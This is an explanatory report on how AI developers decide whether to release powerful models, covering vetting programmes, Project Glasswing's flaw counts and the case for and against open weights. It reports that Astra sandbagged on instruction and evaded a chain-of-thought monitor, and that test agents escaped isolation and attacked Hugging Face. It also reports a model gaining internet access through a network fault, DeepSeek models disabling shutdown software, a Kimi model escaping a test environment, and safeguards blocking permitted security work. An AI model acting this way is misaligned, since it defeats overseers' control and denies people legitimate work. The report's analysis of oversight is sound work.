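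A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI also tested whether a monitoring program could catch the sandbagging by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. When Astra was also told to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if it tried to sandbag covertly. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that it has hidden its abilities in real tests.

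Other problems, such as Astra's memory of old V8 flaws, make a model look more capable than it is. In one biology test, the name of a setting in the test's software revealed that each question had a single right answer, and some early versions of the model detected this. OpenAI is retiring that test.

The tools around a model also affect the result. ExploitBench supplies the flawed program, a description of the flaw, its fix and a set of debugging tools, all of which make the task easier than attacking an unfamiliar system. OpenAI ran some of its cyber tests with the wider permissions that Daybreak Blue users get, so those scores overstate what an ordinary subscriber can do. But outsiders may build better tools after a release, which could make the same weights more dangerous than when the developer rated them. AISLE's argument about small models implies that this applies to weaker models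 too.

As models approach a capability threshold, it becomes harder to rule out that they have crossed it. When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, it said the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Anthropic did not want the decision to depend on that assessment alone, so it published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

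### Motives and outside checks

A company has commercial reasons both to withhold a model and to release it. Announcing that a model is too dangerous for the public also advertises its power, which critics suspected was OpenAI's motive with GPT-2. A company might also lack the computing power to serve everyone, or prefer to sell to a few large customers first. But a withheld model earns little, and competitors may catch up. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra while it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and a few days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. This doesn't prove that money decided any of the three cases, but it is a reason for someone without a stake in the outcome to check the evidence.

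Outsiders have had some access to Astra. Before its release, the nonprofit SecureBio tested its biological abilities and the security company Irregular tested its cyber abilities. The AI Security Institute tested whether Astra could evade monitoring and found that it could solve much harder mathematics problems than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing out any reasoning. A monitor can't read reasoning that the model doesn't write out. The institute had limited time and couldn't complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, which are closer to how the model would act in practice.

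In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators may see unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, depending on the evaluation. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

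This is less than Altman promised. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Access to messages and staff matters because outsiders can't ask for a document they don't know exists. The agreements concern what evaluators may see and publish, so OpenAI's leadership still decides whether to release a model.

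### Harm before release

All three decisions were about who outside the company should get a model. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents caused serious harm before any such decision arose. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks and had reduced their safeguards to see their full ability. The agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

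OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. But developers have to remove some of those safeguards to find out what a model can do, so a dangerous-capability test can be riskier than ordinary use. The Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development only for Critical models, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. Astra was not involved in the attack. Anthropic has since found that its own models broke into real systems during tests, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

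OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the attack, strengthened the isolation of its test systems and began rewriting the framework. It also added monitoring designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. On 20 September, a model in training still got past the network restrictions through a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses, and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* recounts. It now trains frontier models without a live internet connection and has built a control that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

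On 28 September OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the documentation should ideally become a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that such arguments are hard to make rigorous for AI because new abilities emerge as models improve. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

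Isolation also becomes less practical once a company starts using a new model for its own work. OpenAI's staff give models more access to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages, because the models would be much less useful without it. The company then relies more on monitoring and on the model behaving well, but in its own tests Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when told to.

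## How does restricted access work, and what has it achieved?

A developer that gives a model only to vetted users has to decide who qualifies, how to check them, and what to do if one of them misuses the model. It also has to work quickly, because restricted access is meant to give defenders a head start, which is the time between a capability's first restricted use and its wide availability from any source. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such programmes for cybersecurity and biology.

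### How vetting works

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives security professionals access to Claude models with fewer cyber safeguards. The ordinary Claude models let anyone review code, fix known flaws or sort through security alerts without approval. People may need approval for work that resembles an attack, such as penetration testing, in which a team tries to break into a system with its owner's permission. Since 6 October 2026 the programme has had three tiers.

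| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
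| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data are forbidden in every tier.

Anthropic first checks applicants' identity. An individual shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants also describe their security work, and those who want Red Team Access must support this with evidence. A testing firm can cite an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent test report, contract or client reference.

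The users' own security matters because a thief who takes over an approved account can do whatever its owner could. Every organisation needs multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. For Red Team Access, organisations also need background checks, devices that they control and limits on outgoing network connections. Organisations attest to these measures themselves, so the arrangement relies partly on their honesty. From 15 December, Anthropic will no longer accept API keys, the codes that let software reach the model, from Defense Access users. Anyone who copies a key can use it.

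Anthropic normally stores vetted users' prompts and the model's responses, by default for 30 days with its Mythos models. Automated systems look for misuse, and people can review what the systems flag. Some companies can't let a supplier keep confidential data, so Anthropic has exempted certain customers and is building a system that would keep the records on the customer's own infrastructure.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. A security firm also needs separate approval before it uses the model on a client's behalf, and can lose access if it doesn't ask first. Through monitoring, Anthropic can see that a tester is attacking a network but may not know whether the network's owner agreed. It therefore asks in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

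### Project Glasswing

The best-known restricted programme began with much less paperwork, because Anthropic chose the first members. In April 2026 it withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's skill at exploiting software flaws. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

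Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

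Anthropic then found a way to help defenders without letting them instruct the model. Since August, business customers have been able to scan their code with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes but can't ask Mythos to write an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user steer the model. That seems right, although a list of flaws would also help an attacker who has someone else's code. Anthropic says the product is for code the customer owns.

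In October, Glasswing's members moved to the Specialized Access tier, and other defenders could apply for Mythos models through the three tiers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, prices for the latest version start at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of what Mythos Preview cost.

### One model in two forms

Anthropic sells the model behind Mythos 5.2 to the general public as Claude Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Vetted users of Mythos face fewer of these safeguards. Life scientists can apply for Mythos through a separate verification programme, since the model's biological abilities are also restricted.

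The pairing gives ordinary users the benefit of most of what the model can do. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on one set of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the safeguards barely reduced performance there. They hindered security work more, at least at first. Fable 5 blocked cyber tasks that could serve either attack or defence. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began to let the public search for vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them, and said that its new cyber safeguards blocked 60% fewer harmless requests.

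Anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards is using the same model as the vetted professionals, whereas under the original Glasswing arrangement an outsider first had to get into a restricted account. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that no developer it knew of had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release of a model like Mythos. Fable 5 came out the same month, with a broad block on cyber work. Soon afterwards the US government had Anthropic temporarily suspend access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

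### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It later added more tiers for people willing to do more to prove they were defenders, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes. Individuals and organisations can apply, and OpenAI considers who they are, what they plan to do, the risks, and how much they could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. It gave one restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to American and British government institutes so they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards, according to SecurityBrief UK.

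OpenAI acknowledges in its application form for businesses, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, that identity checks and questions about intended use won't prevent all misuse, but it expects them to reduce misuse in combination with other safeguards.

For biology, OpenAI also wants applicants to have a verifiable affiliation with an organisation and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. An earlier scheme, set out in *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, was open only to select institutions with service agreements, and OpenAI reviewed their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. The emphasis on institutions is easier to justify in biology than in cybersecurity because most serious biological research needs a supervised laboratory, while many good security researchers work alone. A software company can also repair a flaw after an attack, but there is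 no equivalent for a pathogen that has started to spread.

### What Glasswing found, and how much got fixed

By 22 May 2026, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

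Outsiders can't check the total of 10,000, because companies usually keep a flaw secret until users have had time to install a fix. Anthropic gave more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. In the table, "serious" means high or critical severity.

| Open-source flaws, as of 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Mythos Preview reported | 23,019 |
| Flaws that the model estimated were serious | 6,202 |
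| Flaws from that group that people had assessed | 1,752 |
| Assessed flaws that turned out to be real | 1,587 |
| Assessed flaws that people confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported serious flaws that maintainers had fixed | 75 |

(The 530 include some flaws that only the model had rated, because certain maintainers asked for reports without waiting for a human check.)

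About nine in ten of the assessed flaws were real. One was in wolfSSL, a security library used on billions of devices, and would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake website for a bank. But finding flaws had become much faster than fixing them. Maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious one, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. The Cloud Security Alliance noted that they had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws of all severities that Anthropic had reported.

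The number of fixes in May was low partly because maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. That explanation had weakened by about the end of August, when Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), he counted 202 fixed flaws out of 26,153 findings, or 0.8%. This percentage understates the project's progress because Anthropic had not yet checked or reported most of the findings. Maintainers had fixed about 9% of those it had reported and not withdrawn.

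Garrity's other findings are more damaging. Of the flaws that both Claude and a project's maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings, more than the 202 fixes in the ledger. Anthropic's dashboard gave 421 fixes, and Garrity couldn't reconcile the two counts. At least 18 flaws had been fixed before Anthropic reported them, so a slow report can also waste the effort of checking it. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained about the data. He accepted that the model was finding many flaws, but denied that it was better at this than other models and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

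A stronger model would not have solved the main problem. In the three weeks after Claude Security launched, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic explained that these companies were repairing their own code, whereas open-source projects usually depend on volunteers and a slower process for reporting flaws privately. So the head start was most useful to companies with staff who could act on the results. Nobody has published an estimate of how many attacks the fixes prevented, and it would be hard to make one.

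Fixing flaws quickly can also cause damage. In November 2026 Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities, nearly 20 times as many as in the same month a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age* (2026). Email and other Microsoft services failed for about a day that month, and flights across the United States stopped because of a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration. Several officials and experts suspected rushed fixes, which companies sometimes install without full testing. The causes remain uncertain, and the aviation agency blamed old equipment, according to Business Standard's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*. Many companies were also using publicly available AI tools to find flaws, so neither the fixes nor any disruption can be attributed to Glasswing alone.

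Defenders could reduce the rush by fixing the most dangerous flaws first. Attackers were known to have used 1,363 of the roughly 100,000 vulnerabilities that became public in 2026. A programme that reports thousands of flaws and overrates their severity makes it harder to tell which ones to fix first.

### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

On 21 April, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bloomberg reported that a group of people had been using it without permission. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Its members gathered information about unreleased AI models on a private Discord channel, and one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) reported that they guessed the model's online location using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that helps train AI systems.

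The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had reached its core systems or gone beyond the contractor's environment. Anthropic did not confirm the access in that statement, but the live demonstration is strong evidence that it happened.

Choosing partners carefully would not have prevented this access, because the group got in through a supplier. A criminal gang could have used the same route and would have had no reason to reveal it to a journalist. But because Anthropic kept the weights, it could shut the group out once Anthropic found the route.

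### Legitimate work that safeguards blocked

Defenders and attackers make many of the same requests. A company may need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is dangerous, and a filter can't determine the purpose from the request alone. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes how Claude blocked his security work until Anthropic approved him a few days later. Anthropic warns verified users that they may still meet refusals for work their tier allows. OpenAI has acknowledged that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some life scientists.

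Vetting also makes mistakes. According to a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, Anthropic instantly verified one security researcher who couldn't join OpenAI's programme as an individual, even though the identity check succeeded. OpenAI's support staff told the researcher that they had no way to pass the case on. One complaint can't show how common the problem is. Neither company's public rules show how many honest applicants fail, which would be one of the most useful things to know about these programmes.

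### Who is left out?

Independent researchers can apply to Anthropic only for Defense Access, and they need a paid plan. They can check whether a flaw is real, but however skilled they are, they can't get the tier for writing exploits or testing other organisations' defences. Small testing firms can apply for that tier, but a six-month-old firm with no accreditation or recent public credit would not qualify. Large companies can also spare staff to gather certificates and set up the required security controls.

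Access also varies by country. The June expansion included organisations in Canada, Australia, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and eight European countries, according to a *Financial Times* list in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries*. The list, which may be incomplete, includes no African or Latin American country. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police forces. It reviews every new applicant for Specialized Access together with the US government, so a foreign power company's chances depend partly on that government.

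Some of these limits are hard to avoid. If a government can compel a local company to share its account, vetting the company's staff won't help. But attackers also target the countries excluded for this reason, and people there use much of the same software.

Anthropic's main answer is that fixes reach more people than access does. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who could never have joined Glasswing. This is a good answer for widely used software, but these fixes don't help a hospital whose records system was written by a local firm, because none of the partners will examine that code. Claude Security covers part of this gap for businesses that can pay for an enterprise plan, and approved security firms may use the stronger models for their clients if they give them only the finished work.

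Open-source maintainers have received more direct help. The original $4 million in donations went to the Apache Software Foundation and to two security projects through the Linux Foundation. In August Anthropic added a fund of $35 million in credits for organisations that fix open-source flaws, automate scanning and repair, or try to make projects resistant to whole classes of attack. The credits pay for use of Claude, which can draft a fix, but a maintainer still has to decide whether the fix is safe. Money for another reviewer might help a volunteer with 50 unread reports more than extra use of a model that can add to the backlog. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

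### Did defenders get early warning about encryption?

Everyone without access to the strongest models depends on those with access to share what they learn. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had made discoveries that threatened some of the encryption in use today. The companies had told the government privately, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article in Hindustan Times, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The NSA urged operators of sensitive government systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers as well as ordinary ones.

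Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that the government's encryption warning caused some alarm, but experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. In a joint statement with two other government bodies, the NSA said the recent advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, publicly supported the upgrade.

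Two days earlier Anthropic had published a separate result about lattices, the mathematical structures behind two common post-quantum algorithms. It had found a theoretical attack that would need a large quantum computer and far more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already impractical. Independent cryptographers who reviewed the work called its scale "galactic", according to ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026). Anthropic agreed that the attack had no practical consequences for today's systems, but said it had become less confident in the long-term security of these lattices. The NSA's warning concerned a different discovery, which officials would not identify.

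Defenders therefore got advance notice, in that the government told them to act before anyone had reported an attack based on the discovery. But the notice was vague. A bank learned that it should upgrade, which the NSA had already been recommending, but not which weakness had made this more urgent or how long it had. The vagueness is defensible, because publishing the details would also have helped attackers. It is less clear that restricted access deserves credit for the warning. The companies could have reported the discovery privately under any release policy, although if the model had been open to everyone, someone else might have found the same weakness and kept quiet about it.

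Early warning also can't protect information that has already been copied. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. A company that changes its encryption next month will protect its new messages, but anyone who stored the old ones can keep them until someone finds a way to decrypt them.

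## When is it safe to publish a model's weights?

The defenders' head start ends once anyone can download a model with the same abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI can vet their own users, but they can't stop another developer from publishing a comparable model. A developer that publishes one can't take it back. The decision to publish therefore affects many people who never chose to use the model.

### The case for publishing

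Researchers who have the weights can study how a model arrives at its answers, try to strip out its safeguards, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version. The developer of a hosted model can forbid such tests or retire the version. DeepSeek cites outside scrutiny as one reason it publishes weights, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site 观察者网. AISLE included several open-weight models in its comparison when it questioned how unusual Claude Mythos Preview was at recognising software flaws.

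Publication also increases competition. Any company with enough hardware can sell access to an open-weight model, so none can charge much more than the cost of computing. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that OpenAI and Anthropic now face cheaper rivals that customers can host and adapt themselves. Chinese developers have a further motive to publish. Cheung and Wang (2026) argue in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that open weights help China make up for a shortage of computing power and give its chipmakers a model to design for.

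A hospital that runs its own copy of a model keeps its patients' records in-house and depends less on a supplier that might raise prices, drop the model or have to cut customers off. When the US government had Anthropic suspend access to Claude Fable 5 in 2026, users could only wait or switch to an alternative. A company with its own copy of an open-weight model could have kept working.

The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports a security argument from Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. Moonshot says open weights help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. This answers one of the complaints about Anthropic's and OpenAI's vetting programmes, because a small firm that maintains a hospital's records system could scan its code without applying for access.

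### The case against publishing

A developer can't monitor copies of a model that run on other people's machines, or stop hackers from using those copies by closing their accounts. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in October 2026 researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

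The developer also can't recall a faulty model once its weights are published. In October, independent testers found that one DeepSeek model could disable software meant to shut it down, Reuters reports. Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute. Copies of published weights keep any such fault, and users can remove the model's built-in safeguards with further training.

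Zhang doubts that defenders gain as much from open models as attackers do. Defenders have to guard every way in because an attacker needs only one successful exploit. They also have to be careful about letting unreliable AI tools change systems that people depend on. Zhang cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards the view that attackers have the advantage, at least in the short term. A poll is weak evidence, but the slow repairs under Project Glasswing also suggest that attackers have the advantage.

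Bengio and colleagues describe a general dilemma in AI policy, in which acting too early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed. For a developer deciding whether to publish weights, uncertainty is a reason to delay, because a mistaken delay is easier to correct than a mistaken release. A developer that waits three months and finds nothing wrong can still publish, and the world has lost three months of benefits, but a developer that finds a serious danger after publishing can't recall the weights.

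This uncertainty can't justify unlimited delay, though, because it never disappears. A developer that insisted on proof of safety would never publish anything. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that today's tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

### Marginal risk as a procedure

Developers can more easily ask whether publication would make things worse than they already are. Kapoor and colleagues turned this idea of marginal risk into a procedure in 2024. Its main steps are:

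1. Name the threat, including who would cause the harm and how.
2. Establish what that person could already do without the model, using search engines, textbooks, hired help or other AI systems.
3. Estimate what the model would add. The best evidence is an experiment in which one group has the model and another does not, but developers more often compare test scores.
4. Count the defences that already exist, and consider how easily people could strengthen them.

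For phishing, whether a model's weights seem safe to publish depends on whether the developer defines the threat as better emails or more of them. Criminals already write convincing phishing emails, so a model that improves the wording adds little to any single email. Spam filters and browser warnings still work, whoever wrote the text. But the model might let one criminal send a million different messages, each tailored to its recipient, and filters that look for many copies of the same text would then catch fewer of them.

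Zhang thinks developers are often too vague about who the attacker is. He proposes that they specify six attributes before testing: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. The same model might help a lone biology student a great deal but a state laboratory hardly at all, so a test on students would reveal little about how much the model helps the laboratory.

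Choosing a baseline is harder. A developer could compare its model with having no AI at all, with the best open-weight model or with the best hosted one, and the results might be very different. Comparison with a hosted model can make an open release look safer than it is, because even if the two models score the same, the hosted model's owner can monitor use and ban users, which makes it less useful to an attacker. Kapoor and colleagues applied their procedure to existing studies of misuse and found that the research was not good enough to establish the marginal risk of open models.

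### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Because attackers could remove the larger model's refusals and train it for harmful work, OpenAI did both itself before the release and described the results in a paper.

OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with dangerous requests, until it rarely refused. It then tried to make the model as capable as possible in two areas. For biology, it trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

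OpenAI asked two questions about the altered model. One was whether it reached the High threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework, which would have required strong safeguards. OpenAI concluded that it did not. The altered model did worse overall than o3, a leading hosted model that OpenAI had rated below High.

OpenAI also asked whether publishing gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download, so it compared gpt-oss with open-weight models including DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. Zhang reports that on tasks testing practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, and the other leading open models did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

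OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss after deciding that the model might slightly increase the biological ability available in open models but would not advance it substantially. Zhang's summary of the same finding, that the release could add new biological risk, sounds more worrying. The two descriptions are compatible because a small increase in ability could still add risk, and readers will differ on how much added risk they would accept.

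The method was much better than testing the model as an ordinary user would encounter it. OpenAI also had more expertise and computing power than most attackers, so its altered version was probably close to the most dangerous that anyone could have made at the time. But attackers can keep the weights and apply techniques invented later. The biology comparison is also less reassuring than it seems, since gpt-oss added little partly because other developers had already published models that scored close to experts.

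### When small additions become large

Suppose every developer follows the same rule and publishes a model only if it adds less than 3 percentage points to the best open model's score on a dangerous task. The score starts at 20%. Each release becomes the baseline for the next, so 15 releases that each add slightly under 3 points could take the score to nearly 65% without any developer breaking the rule.

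Harm may also grow faster than test scores do. If an attack needs ten steps in a row, and a model completes each step with probability p and can't try again, the model completes the whole attack with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all ten | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10.7% | |
| 85% | 19.7% | 9.0 points |
| 90% | 34.9% | 15.2 points |
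| 95% | 59.9% | 25.0 points |

Equal improvements on single steps produce increasingly large improvements on the whole attack. In real attacks, the steps aren't independent and a person can help with the difficult ones, but the calculation still shows how a series of modest gains on short tests could hide a large change in what an attacker can finish.

For any single release, the case for judging by marginal risk holds: refusing to publish a model achieves little if someone else has already published a similar one. But total risk grows because every developer reasons this way, and one company can't prevent that by holding back. Developers could instead agree to measure risk against a fixed baseline, such as the open models available on a certain date, but it would go out of date. After a few years they would be withholding models weaker than those everyone already had, which would inconvenience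 users without protecting anyone.

A better solution is to combine the comparison to existing open models with a fixed limit on dangerous ability. A developer could rely on the comparison alone if its model is clearly behind those models, but would also have to show that the model stays below the limit if it would be more capable than any of them. OpenAI did something like this with gpt-oss, using a High threshold that doesn't rise when a competitor publishes a better model. The limit only works as intended if other developers also respect it.

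### How far behind are open models?

The lag between closed and open models determines how long defenders have before an ability becomes available to anyone. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the lag at about four months in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Zhang, writing in June, gives six months to a year, but that range comes from work Epoch did in 2025.

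Epoch's figure describes general ability across many benchmarks. A model can catch up in mathematics while staying well behind at writing exploits, and developers can train their models to do well on popular tests. How far behind an open model appears also depends on which test is used and which rival it is compared with. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an open model from December 2025, is an example. According to Zhang, it beat GPT-5, then about four months old, on many well-known reasoning benchmarks and matched Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released only weeks earlier. These results don't show that open models had caught up in everything.

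The AI Security Institute's figure is more relevant to cyberattacks, but it doesn't cover biology. Success on set tasks also doesn't guarantee success against a company that is defending itself. Neither figure can include models that developers haven't shared with anyone, so the true lag behind the best existing model may be longer.

Cheung and Wang report that leading Chinese AI founders consider China about two years behind the United States because it lacks computing power. This doesn't necessarily contradict a lag of a few months, because a company can match results from a few months earlier fairly cheaply and still lack the computing power to build next year's leading model.

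If the institute's range applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, an open model with similar cyber skills would have appeared between August and November. The range is an estimate for cyber tasks in general, so it is only a rough guide for one unusually capable model. But it suggests that defenders should plan for a head start of months, which could be longer if a developer withholds an ability from its open models.

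### Filtering the training data

Developers usually teach a model to refuse near the end of training, after it has learned the dangerous material. With filtering, the developer removes certain documents from the data before training, so the model never learns what is in them and an attacker has to teach it from the beginning.

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some of them on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. They then attacked the filtered models by training them further on 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training, and filtering did not noticeably damage their unrelated abilities. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt,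 so an attacker who has the right documents, or gives the model a search tool, can get around part of the protection.

Moonshot has since tried filtering on a model hundreds of times larger. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, it removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

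Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but the filtered model still succeeded on most of the test. K3.1 Pro also did better than Moonshot's previous model, so the company was still planning to release a model with improved cyber ability. Moonshot's stated aim is to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This aim allows it to release weights that extend what open models can do, as long as a closed model can do more.

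Nobody outside the company has verified these scores. A more useful test would also retrain the filtered model on hacking material, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and measure how quickly the difference disappears. Without this, the scores mainly measure what an attacker could do with the model before retraining it.

Filtering training data may work less well for cyberattacks than for biology. A developer can remove many documents about dangerous viruses and still have a good general model. But writing exploits draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which customers pay for, and Mythos Preview became good at writing exploits without special training. A company that keeps improving its models' general coding may also give them much of the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

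Filtering also removes material that would help a model assist defenders. Tencent excluded material on reverse engineering and penetration testing from the training of its Hy4 model, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Security staff need both skills, for example to work out what malware does. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that filtering balances cost and effectiveness well but that no current method eliminates the risk.

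### DeepSeek's conditions for publication

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, one of the best-known publishers of open weights, set out when it would keep a model's weights private. The policy covers four areas of risk: large-scale cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers, and loss of human control. DeepSeek compares a new model with existing ones in each area separately, so a model that is ordinary overall could still get the strictest rating for cyberattacks.

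| Level | Ability in a given risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | DeepSeek analyses its red lines, reduces the risks, and gets approval from its ethics committee |
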